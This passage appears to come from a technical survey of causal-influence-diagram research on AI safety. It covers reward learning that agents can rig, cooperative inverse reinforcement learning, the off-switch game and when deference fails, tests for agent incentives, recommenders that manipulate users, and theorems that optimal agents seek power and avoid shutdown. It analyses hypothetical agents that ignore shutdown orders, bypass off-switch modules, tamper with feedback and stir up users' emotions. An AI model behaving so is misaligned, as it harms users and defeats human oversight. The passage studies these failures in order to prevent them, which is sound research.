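Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a grid of twelve squares with money, a stethoscope and the two parents. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step. An agent that asked nobody continued to assign equal probability to the two reward functions. The researchers compared a standard agent, which adopted the first answer it got, with a "counterfactual" agent, which pursued whatever the mother would have said if asked. They also used the mother's answer as the standard of correctness.

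| Answers the parents give | What the standard agent learns to do | Reward it credits itself with | Correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
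| Always the same, "banker" or "doctor" equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the standard agent avoids asking because any answer would leave it with the reward function that gives only 1 point. As long as it doesn't ask, it can value the money at half of 10 points. The scale problem matters here too, because the agent would have gained nothing by staying ignorant if both careers had given the same reward.

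### Two ways to make learning uninfluenceable

Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that meet Armstrong's stronger condition. One is *direct learning*, the case from the previous section in which the agent infers the intended reward function, a hidden parameter, from what the user tells it. On the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible to learn what to collect. It would ignore a source it knew to be untrustworthy.

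The other design uses a *counterfactual reward function*. The agent maximises the reward function that would have been implemented if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that will be written in an envelope in an hour. This agent can write the message itself, but it would gain nothing by doing so if it had to maximise the reward that would have been written had nobody switched it on.

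What reason might an agent still have to influence the user's data? For direct learning, Everitt and colleagues show that only one is left, which is to make the data more informative about the intended reward function. This requires three assumptions about the diagram:

- The data do not directly affect later states of the world.
- The intended reward function does not directly affect the states, so the data carry no hints about how the world works.
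- The rewards do not depend on the data.

The first and third assumptions imply that the data can affect the reward only through what the agent does after reading them, so the data matter to the agent only as information. The second assumption implies that the only useful information the data can provide is about the intended reward function.

Several familiar designs break one of these assumptions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) diagrams reward modelling, in which a system learns a model of the reward from human feedback and is rewarded according to that model. The feedback therefore affects the rewards, which breaks the third assumption and can give the agent a reason to manipulate the feedback.

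Even when all three assumptions hold, an agent that seeks better information can be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. The result does not limit how the agent may obtain its information or what the user may suffer in the process. The mouse that tasted cheese it expected to dislike also accepted a likely bad experience to gain information, but the experience was its own. An agent uncertain about a user's wishes will consider harm to the user only if its candidate utility functions include that harm.

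The two designs also fail in different ways. Direct learning depends on the designer's prior and likelihood. If the likelihood assumes that the user is trying to achieve the task, the agent will misinterpret data it has corrupted. The counterfactual design avoids this problem if the agent can learn by observation how users update reward functions. But the agent may disregard a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable one requires designers to decide a great deal in advance.

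### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recast this as a game between a human and a robot. Nature draws a parameter θ from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees θ. Both then act, observe each other's actions, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. In a diagram, θ is a preference node for the human and a hidden parameter for the robot, with arrows to the rewards and the human's decisions but none to the robot's decisions.

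In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot's prior over θ is uniform, and the human makes two staples exactly when θ is below 1/3. After seeing two staples, the robot believes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. It should act as though θ were 1/6, because it will learn nothing more before it acts. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15.

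The human can do better by choosing items that teach the robot her preferences than by choosing the items she likes best. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one item of each kind is worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore choose one of each, which loses her 0.02 now but gains her 4.1 later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as an expert would when working alone is not always the best way to teach the robot. In simulated navigation tasks, robots did better when they learned from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones.

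A robot that does not expect a person to teach it may never become certain of that person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for two candidate goals when every action that is best for the first is also best for the second. For example, a robot might wonder whether someone wants coffee in particular or would be just as happy with tea. If the person makes coffee, a robot with an even prior should put the probability that they want coffee in particular at only 2/3, since someone happy with either would have made coffee half the time. Making the person more rational does not raise this figure.

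Solving the game exactly is difficult, although the robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation exponentially by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. The method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger problems solved this way, the human again taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

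Everitt and colleagues classify cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a form of direct learning. But in their 2019 diagram of it, the human's actions also change the state of the world, so the first of the three assumptions does not hold. A robot whose goal is a cleared table has a reason to get the human to clear it that is unrelated to learning what she wants.

### The off-switch game

A robot that is uncertain about what a human wants may have a reason to let her switch it off. In the off-switch game, the robot can carry out an action worth U to the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it proceed or switches it off. She knows U, but the robot does not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the hidden parameter explicit by adding a first move in which nature chooses U and only the human sees the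 choice.

Suppose U is +1, 0 or −1 with the mouse's probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the robot acts at once, it expects 0.4. If it waits for a rational human, she lets it proceed when the action is good and stops it when the action is bad, so it expects 0.6. The difference, 0.2, is the robot's incentive to wait, and it equals the value of the information in her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this incentive is never negative when the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If she pressed the switch at random, her decision would carry no information, and waiting could never be better than the best of acting and switching off.

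Real people make mistakes. A common model makes the probability that the human lets the robot proceed

1 / (1 + exp(−β × U))

The rationality parameter β determines how sharply she favours the better option. At 0 she tosses a coin, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the formula with 1/β in place of β.) If she makes the wrong choice with probability e when the action is good or bad, the robot that waits expects

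0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × e = 0.6 − 0.8e

This exceeds 0.4 only if e is below 0.25, which requires β to be above about 1.1. If the human is less rational than this, the robot does better by bypassing her. That can be the right result, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a general formula for the incentive to wait:

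Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to let the robot proceed as U rises. A correction is any case in which she overrules what the robot would have chosen alone. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choice tracks U. The second term is what the robot would lose if her corrections were random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot's work was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A robot that overestimated its uncertainty did less valuable work because it made poor use of what it knew about its user. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

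### When deference fails

The robot defers less as it learns. Suppose the robot in the example becomes more confident, and now gives the good action a probability of 0.9 and the neutral and bad ones 0.05 each. Acting at once is worth 0.85, and waiting is worth more only if the human errs less than about one time in nineteen. The required β rises from 1.1 to 2.9, though the human is no less competent than before. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for a robot that receives a series of orders. As it learns θ, it comes to obey only the orders that are optimal for the human.

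They regard this as a benefit, provided the robot's model is correct. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders, while one that acts on its best estimate of her preferences does at least as well on average. If she is perfectly rational, the best robot always obeys her. The robot disobeys often only after it has learned enough for its disobedience to help her.

This reply works only if what the robot learns is true. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error misleads the robot. The robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky route is therefore worth either 2 or −50. One time in ten, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky route at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever it believes about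 θ. In 5% of cases the error occurs when θ = 1 and the human loses 50, which is an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. No policy the human adopts can make up for that, because no route is worth more than 2.

Letting her order a shutdown partway along the risky route doesn't help. The faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more, so it won't stop even if she orders it to. The robot is uncertain about θ, but this is the wrong thing to be uncertain about. Carey notes that a wrong prior can have the same effect.

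Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard against bad models. The robot obeys for a trial period while checking how well it predicts the human's orders, and continues to obey if it predicts them badly. They also found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something the human cares about, while irrelevant extra features make it more obedient. They therefore recommend that designers include too many features rather than too few, and that robots err on the side of obedience for now. Carey answers that the trial would miss some errors. If a robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, it will predict the human's choices perfectly during the trial and may then carry out the bad one every time.

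Carey's own proposal is a small, separately verified module that shuts the robot down on command, whatever the rest of the program calculates. In the example, this lets the human get 0.9 on average by ordering the safe route and shutting the robot down if it takes the risky one. But a faulty robot will bypass the module if it can find a way. Rewarding shutdown can lead even a sound robot to shut down instead of working. Giving the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the module would leave it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it would leave it even slightly better off. The robot therefore also needs a reason to keep the module, and Carey leaves open how to provide one.

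Deference can fail even if the robot's model is correct and the human is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider cases where the robot knows something the human does not. In one example, an assistant has file-deletion code that works on only one of two versions of an operating system. Only the human knows which version she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

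| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human has version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Human has version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse when she is on version 1, where running the code would be worth −1 on average, and agree when she is on version 2, where it would be worth +2. Their expected utility is then 1. In the best joint plan, the assistant runs code for version 1 without asking and asks only about code for version 2, so it bypasses her half the time. She can give the same answers as before, and their expected utility rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75.

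Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to the human without loss if she knows everything relevant that it knows. Between this case and its opposite, giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. Their model assumes that asking the human does not itself reduce utility. They cite a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the original game's main conclusions depend on this assumption.

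The alternative to relying on uncertainty is to require human control directly. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) use causal influence diagrams to define *shutdown instructability*. An agent with this property follows shutdown instructions fully and does not inappropriately influence the human's decision to give them. They prove that such an agent benefits the human and leaves her in control. They also analyse three earlier algorithms for human control and propose a new one that relies on value-laden concepts such as vigilance and caution.

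## Which incentives can be established without knowing the utility function?

Some facts about an agent's incentives follow from the graph alone, so they hold for every utility function that the graph allows. In the mouse's diagram, no path of arrows leads from the mouse's move, D, to the position of the cheese, S, so the mouse has no reason to choose a move for its effect on S, whatever it wants. A mouse that likes cheese has a reason to influence the result, T, but an indifferent mouse doesn't, so the graph alone can't establish whether the mouse has this incentive.

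*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) defines four incentives for diagrams with one decision and gives a graphical test for each. Some of the definitions compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise, which cannot be computed from probability tables alone. The paper therefore uses a structural causal influence model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its parents and its own random input. For example, the random input to T determines whether the mouse slips on an icy floor.

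### The four incentives and their tests

A variable has *value of information* if observing it before deciding lets the agent expect more utility. A mouse with θ = +1 expects a utility of 1 if it sees S and 0 if it doesn't, so seeing S is worth 1 to it. To test a variable X that the decision does not affect, we first draw an arrow from X to D if there isn't one already. X passes unless D and the agent's other observations d-separate it from the utility nodes that D can affect. S passes because the path S → T → U stays open once we know D.

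In 2019, Everitt and colleagues gave the example of a system that recommends a calorie intake to a user. The system can't measure the user's physical activity, so it relies on a step count. An estimate of walking distance that comes only from the step count fails the test, because it adds no information beyond that count.

There is a *response incentive* on X if every optimal policy responds to X, meaning some intervention on X would change the decision. The test begins by deleting the information links from all observations that fail the first test, since an optimal policy can ignore them. X passes if a directed path from X to D remains.

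In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school an applicant attends, and the school affects the grade, but gender affects neither. The link from gender to the prediction is therefore removed, while the path from race through school remains, so race passes the test for a response incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on race exists exactly when every optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair, meaning that it would predict differently for some applicants if their race were different. Hiding the school from the predictor removes the incentive. Race has no value of information as long as the predictor sees the school, so a variable can affect every optimal decision without being worth observing.

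A variable X has *value of control* if the agent could expect more utility by choosing how X depends on its parents as well as making its own decision. X passes this test if a directed path leads from X to a utility node after the same deletions.

An *instrumental control incentive* also requires that the agent can influence X. Let pa_D be what the agent observes, and let X_d be the value X would have taken if the agent had decided d. The incentive exists if some d gives, for every optimal policy,

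E[U with X set to X_d | pa_D] ≠ E[U | pa_D]

On the left-hand side, X takes the value it would have under the alternative decision d, while the actual decision keeps all its other effects. If a cheese-loving mouse sees the cheese on the left and goes left, the right-hand side is 1. The left-hand side is −1 if T takes the value it would have had after a move to the right, so there is an instrumental control incentive on T. The test for this incentive is whether a directed path leads from D through X to a utility node. There is such a path through T but not through S.

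### A recommender that might manipulate its users

Everitt and colleagues apply the tests to a system that chooses posts for a user and tries to maximise clicks. The system sees a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and the influenced opinions.

The original opinions and the model of them pass the first two tests, because they help the system predict clicks and a path leads from them to the choice of posts. Everything except the decision passes the test for value of control, including the original opinions, which the system cannot change. Only the clicks and the influenced opinions pass the test for an instrumental control incentive. The designers want the system to influence clicks but not opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, which would give the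 system a reason to stir up emotions.

An example with invented numbers shows how such an incentive arises. Suppose that a political post polarises the user and an apolitical one does not. Polarised users click on political posts with probability 0.7 and other users with probability 0.4, while everyone clicks on apolitical posts with probability 0.5. The system shows the political post, and the expected number of clicks is 0.7. If it showed the same post but the user had the opinions that would have followed an apolitical one, the expected number would be 0.4, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. If everyone clicked on apolitical posts with probability 0.8, the system would show one of those, and the user's opinions would not affect the expected number of clicks. The incentive would then disappear, even though the graph and the goal of maximising clicks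 are the same.

*Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding clicks predicted from a model of the original user, which removes the path through the influenced opinions. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) instead proposes rewarding the clicks the user would have made after seeing inert posts, which change nobody's opinions. Nobody can observe those clicks directly, but Carey cites a 2022 result by Carroll and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, allows them to be inferred from gradual shifts in a user's behaviour.

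A recommender may change users' opinions even without a reason to, because the videos they already wanted to click on may be persuasive. Carey defines an *impact incentive* to cover such side effects. There is an impact incentive on a variable X if every optimal policy shifts X by more than a set amount from its value under some baseline policy. X passes the graphical test if both X and some utility node are descendants of the decision. Influenced opinions still pass this test after either redesign, so removing the control incentive doesn't guarantee that opinions will stay the same.

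### What the theorems prove about sets of utility functions

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that if X fails a test, no numerical model with that graph contains the incentive. A numerical model consists of an environment and a utility function, so the conclusion holds for every candidate in Θ and for any utility function that fits the graph but that the observer forgot to include. The observer doesn't need a prior to reach this conclusion.

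Completeness means that if X passes the graphical criterion, at least one numerical model with that graph contains the incentive. Carey's proof for instrumental control incentives constructs such a model from a path that runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. If the agent chooses 1, its utility is 1, but the utility would be 0 if X had the value that follows from choosing 0. The proof therefore specifies the environment as well as the utility function. In the mouse example, T would copy D, so going right would always produce cheese, wherever the cheese was initially.

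An observer usually faces a fixed environment and a short list of candidate utility functions. A passed test shows only that the incentive is possible in some environment for some utility function. That environment may not be the observer's, and that utility function may not be on the list. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive exists when the graph allows it. He suggests that a proof might resemble the existing result that variables which are not d-separated are dependent in almost all numerical models. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the tests do not measure how strong an incentive is.

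A failed test is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the graph. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes that the graph's missing arrows represent these assumptions. Suppose the mouse leaves footprints, F, and the graph has an arrow from D to F but none from F to U. Then F fails the test for an instrumental control incentive. If the observer thinks the mouse might enjoy leaving footprints, the graph needs an arrow from F to U, and F passes.

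A graph that covers all the candidate utility functions may contain arrows into U that a particular candidate doesn't use. The observer can delete these and repeat the test, which may rule out an incentive for that candidate without any calculation. Vassend gives a procedure for deciding which arrows to draw. It adds a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own and draws arrows into that node from the variable and its direct effects. Other variables get no such node, although the agent may still have reason to control them as a means to something else.

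A failed test for a response incentive shows only that some optimal policy ignores X, and the agent may follow a different optimal policy. For example, the grade predictor has no response incentive on gender, but it has access to gender and might use it anyway.

### Checking the candidates one at a time

When a variable passes a test, the observer can apply the definition to each candidate θ by putting its utility table into the diagram, finding all the optimal policies, and making the comparison in the definition. PyCID, a Python library that Everitt and colleagues describe in their 2021 summary, can compute optimal policies and incentives for a given numerical model, so a modeller could run it once per candidate. For the mouse on a dry floor, we can do this by hand.

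| Incentive | Does the graph allow it? | θ = +1 | θ = 0 | θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information of S | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Response incentive on S | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Value of control of T | yes | no | no | no |
| Instrumental control incentive on T | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Instrumental control incentive on S | no | no | no | no |

In the third row, T passes the test, so the graph allows it to have value of control, but it has none for any of the candidates. A mouse that sees the cheese on a dry floor can already bring about whichever result it prefers, so it would gain nothing by setting T directly. On the icy floor, the mouse slips a quarter of the time, so a cheese-lover's expected utility is only 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Setting T directly would raise this to 1, so control of T is worth 0.5.

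If Θ is infinite, the observer can't try every candidate but may be able to solve for the ones that produce the incentive. For example, under the first set of click probabilities, the company might value an apolitical click θ times as much as a political one, with θ somewhere between 0.5 and 2. The apolitical post is then worth 0.5θ and the political one 0.7. For θ below 1.4, the system shows the political post and has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Above 1.4, it shows the apolitical post and has no such incentive. At exactly 1.4, both posts are optimal, and one of the optimal policies gains nothing from influencing opinions, so the system does not meet the definition.

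### Some candidates or all of them

In the recommender example, only some candidate utility functions produce the incentive. This may be enough to justify a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the system will manipulate anyone. In the mouse example, if the observer can rule out indifference, both remaining candidates produce an instrumental control incentive on T. The observer then knows that the mouse has a reason to influence whether it gets the cheese, whichever of the two is correct.

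The observer still doesn't know which way the mouse will use its influence. Under one candidate utility function the mouse approaches the cheese, and under the other it flees. Similarly, a response incentive on S under both candidates means that the mouse's move depends on where the cheese is, but doesn't establish that the mouse goes to the cheese. An incentive that is present under all candidates helps an observer identify variables that need protection. To predict what the agent will do to those variables, the observer has to know more about its utility function.

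"Most candidates" is harder to define when Θ is infinite. In the recommender example, the values of θ below 1.4 make up 60% of the range from 0.5 to 2. But the observer could equally have parameterized the utility function by the value of a political click relative to an apolitical one, which is 1/θ and covers the same range. The same candidates make up about 86% of that range. A prior would remove this ambiguity, since the probability of an incentive is the total probability of the candidates that have it. With the earlier prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the mouse has an instrumental control incentive on T with probability 0.7.

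### Power-seeking under most reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define "most" by counting. They study Markov decision processes in which the agent gets a reward for each state it visits. For any reward function, they consider all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, and compare how many of these permutations make each action optimal.

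Suppose a mouse in a larger maze can turn left into a burrow that it can never leave, or right into a hall with doors to two rooms, and it can stay in either room forever. The mouse maximises its average reward over an infinite time, so only the place where it ends up matters. If the burrow and the two rooms all have different rewards, the burrow has the highest in a third of the permutations of these rewards, and turning right is optimal in the other two thirds.

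The general proof uses the same symmetry. If a reward function makes turning left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the burrow and one of the rooms makes turning right better. Swapping twice restores the original, so different reward functions have different swapped versions, and at least as many permutations must favour right as favour left. The second room then gives right a majority. Turner and colleagues prove this whenever the places where an agent can end up after one action include a copy of those available after another, provided the remaining possibilities don't overlap with either group.

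They also define the power of a state as the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s, V*(s) is the highest expected total reward starting from s, and γ is the discount rate, which determines how much later rewards count. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the burrow has power 1/2, the expected value of one draw, and the hall has power 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. Turning right therefore seeks power, as well as being optimal for most permutations.

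Shutdown is like the burrow, since an agent that has been shut down can't go anywhere else. Turner and colleagues prove that if there are at least two other states where an agent could remain, most permutations make it optimal to end up somewhere other than shutdown. Their example is Pac-Man with the usual rules but an arbitrary reward function. If going left means immediate death, another direction is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

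The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments where the agent sees the full state. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises average reward, so it concerns where the agent ends up, not how it gets there. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They expect their conclusions to generalise beyond these assumptions. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

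The main objection is that people don't choose reward functions by shuffling rewards at random. If the maze's designers put the best reward in the burrow nine times out of ten, the mouse should turn left nine times out of ten, although most permutations favour turning right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking, but their theorems don't support this conjecture about designers. If an observer has a short list of candidate reward functions, the list may not contain the permutations, and then counting permutations gives no information about how many candidates favour power.

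### Why pooling the candidates can mislead

An observer with a prior can find the incentives of an agent that doesn't know θ by averaging the candidate utility functions into one, as the previous section showed. If the agent does know θ, averaging can miss incentives the agent has or suggest incentives it doesn't have.

Suppose θ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the mouse can't see which. The average of θ is 0, so every policy has an expected utility of 0 and is optimal. The expected utility is still 0 if T is replaced with the value it would have had after a different move, whichever side the cheese is on. The mouse therefore has no instrumental control incentive on T. But it would have this incentive if it knew θ, whether θ was +1 or −1, because it would get 1 if T kept its value and −1 if T were reversed.

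The graph still contains the path D → T → U, so T passes the test in the pooled diagram even though the incentive is absent. The mouse would gain nothing from seeing the cheese if it never learned θ. But if it can see the cheese, learning θ would raise its expected utility from 0 to 1. So the mouse can have a strong reason to find out what it likes even when it has no reason to control the result. Adding an arrow from D to θ would put θ on a path from the decision to the utility, which would allow an incentive for the reward tampering discussed earlier.

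The incentive on T disappears only because the two candidate utility functions cancel exactly, and whether they cancel depends on how each is scaled. An observer who infers from this that a pooled agent is harmless is therefore relying on the choice of scales.

Pooling can also create an incentive that no candidate has. Suppose a mouse can go left to cheese, right to nuts, or to a box of mixed food in the middle, whose lid opens only if the mouse goes there. The mouse likes either cheese or nuts, with equal probability. Its favourite food is worth 1, the open box 0.8, and the other food and the closed box 0. A mouse that knows its taste goes to its favourite food, where the lid makes no difference, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the lid. A mouse that doesn't know expects 0.5 on either side and 0.8 at the box, so it goes to the box. If the lid had stayed shut, as it would have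 after a move to the left, the mouse would get 0 there, so it does have an instrumental control incentive on the lid.

### Several decisions

Everitt and colleagues' theorems cover one decision, which is enough for supervised learning or for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They report an analysis of the second kind, on how learning algorithms react when people can override their actions. Algorithms that optimise the policy as a black box, such as evolutionary strategies, take every causal effect into account, so they learn to disable an off-switch and to hide their policy. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action assuming the next one will be the best available, does neither. In this analysis, the differences follow from each algorithm's diagram, and experiments in small grid worlds agreed with it.

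If an agent makes several decisions, its incentive at one of them can depend on what it does at the others. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens if the agent enters 9 and then 9 again. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit if it entered 9 first, but not if it entered 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever follows. One can therefore ask whether an incentive exists under every policy for the other decisions, every optimal policy, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy of any kind. Each of these conditions implies the next.

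When a graph has several decisions, the modeller can turn all but one of them into chance nodes and apply the test for one decision. Carey proves that if X fails this test, it has none of the four incentives, whatever the policy for the other decisions and whichever utility function fits the graph. Passing the test establishes even less than it does in a graph with one decision, because the model that contains the incentive may require the agent to act foolishly at the other decisions.

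Carey reports that van Merwijk and colleagues proved a complete test in 2022 for whether an agent needs an observation. The test covers graphs in which the agent forgets only information that no longer helps it decide. Carey's thesis extends part of this result to agents that forget useful information, but there is still no complete test for all graphs.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) applies Koller and Milch's older idea of strategic reliance to structural causal influence models. Decision A *strategically relies* on decision B if changing the rule for B can make an optimal rule for A no longer optimal. In Carey's lock, the second digit relies on the first. If the first digit is wrong, entering 8 next is as good as any other choice, but if the first is right, only 9 is optimal. Koller and Milch's graphical test shows which decisions can rely on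 which others, so a modeller can work out the order in which to solve them.

*MONA* (2025) uses the test for instrumental control incentives to compare two ways of training an agent that takes many actions. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent chooses each action for its effect on all later rewards, so every later state and reward passes the test. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) trains each action only on an immediate reward and an approval reward. These two rewards and the state directly after the action pass the test, but all later states and rewards fail. By soundness, the action has no instrumental control incentive on those later states, whatever numbers are chosen for the rewards. This holds only if later events don't affect the approval. If an overseer waited to see the results before approving an action, the graph would need arrows from later states to the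 approval, and those states would pass.

The result of a test can also depend on which part of a system the modeller treats as the agent. In an example that Carey credits to Paul Christiano, a Q-learning system makes one decision that affects the next state, which determines the reward. If the modeller treats the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, the next state lies on a path to the utility and passes the test for an instrumental control incentive. The modeller could instead treat only the component that picks the action with the highest estimated value as the agent. That estimate depends on the current state and the action, so the next state is a side effect and fails the test. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, whose influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

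## How can goal-directedness be measured when the goal is unknown?

The incentive tests start from a utility function, or from a graph that limits what it can be, and determine what an agent has reason to do. An observer often has to reason from behavior to goals instead. We can record the mouse's moves without knowing what it wants, or whether it wants anything.

Dennett argued in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict its behaviour. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) describes how this observer attributes beliefs and desires to the thing, works out what a rational agent with them would do, and predicts that the thing will do it. On this view, the attribution is justified if such predictions succeed, whatever the thing is made of.

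MacDermott and colleagues quantify this criterion with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance one can predict an agent's decisions by supposing that it pursues a given utility function. The predictions derived from the utility function cover every level of success, from the worst possible to the best, with as few assumptions as possible about how the agent behaves at each level. Assuming that the agent always does what is best would fail badly for the mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, because it would give probability 0 to a fifth of the mouse's moves.

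### The most random policy at each level of success

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where log is the natural logarithm. A coin toss has entropy log 2, or about 0.69. A choice with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 has entropy 0.50, and a certain choice has entropy 0. The entropy of a policy is the average of this quantity over the situations the agent may observe.

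Suppose we know only that the mouse's expected utility is 0.6, with +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. At least two policies fit. In the first, the mouse approaches the cheese with probability 0.8 on either side. In the second, it always approaches cheese on the left and approaches cheese on the right with probability 0.6. The first policy has entropy 0.50 and the second 0.34. By the principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, we should predict the first, since nothing we know suggests that the mouse treats the two sides differently.

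*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives another justification. If an adversary can choose the true policy from all those consistent with what we know, the prediction with the highest entropy has the smallest expected loss. In the mouse example, suppose we predict the lopsided mouse, but the real mouse is lopsided the other way. The real mouse then flees from cheese on the left in a fifth of all runs, an outcome to which we had assigned probability zero. The even prediction does equally well against every mouse whose expected utility is 0.6.

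The mouse can attain any expected utility u between −1 and 1, and for each u the most random policy approaches with probability (1 + u)/2 on both sides. These policies make up the maximum entropy policy set for the mouse's utility function. When an agent makes a single decision, every policy in the set has the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

where s is what the agent observes. The rationality parameter β works as it did for the human in the off-switch game, except that it can now also be negative, which gives policies that do worse than chance. For the mouse, the formula gives an approach probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2β)). At β = 0 it tosses a coin, and as β goes to plus or minus infinity it always approaches or always flees.

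If the agent makes several decisions, we add up their entropies, each given what the agent knew at the time. Gleave and Toyer explain why the sum must exclude the environment's randomness. Otherwise, the model would favour an icy path over a dry one simply because the mouse's final position is harder to predict on ice.

### Scoring the prediction

We score a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the agent actually did. A perfect prediction scores 0 and all others score less. MEG is the score of the best policy in the maximum entropy set, minus the score of predicting that all n options are equally likely:

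MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n)]

The mouse that approaches with probability 0.8 matches the formula above when exp(2β) = 4, so β = log 2. The score is then

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A prediction that gives each action probability 1/2 scores log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. For a mouse that always approaches, the best β is infinite and the prediction is perfect, so its MEG is 0.69, or log 2. The first mouse's β is also log 2, but only by coincidence, since with utilities of 10 and 0 it would be a fifth as large. MacDermott and colleagues give the matching policy's expected utility as 0.8, but that is its probability of approaching, and its expected utility is 0.6.

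One can read MEG as the average evidence per run for the goal-directed policy over random choice. If the mouse approaches in eight of ten runs, that record is about seven times as probable under the policy with β = log 2 as under random choice, since exp(10 × 0.19) ≈ 7. If the perfect mouse approaches in all ten, the record is 1,024 times as probable under its policy as under random choice.

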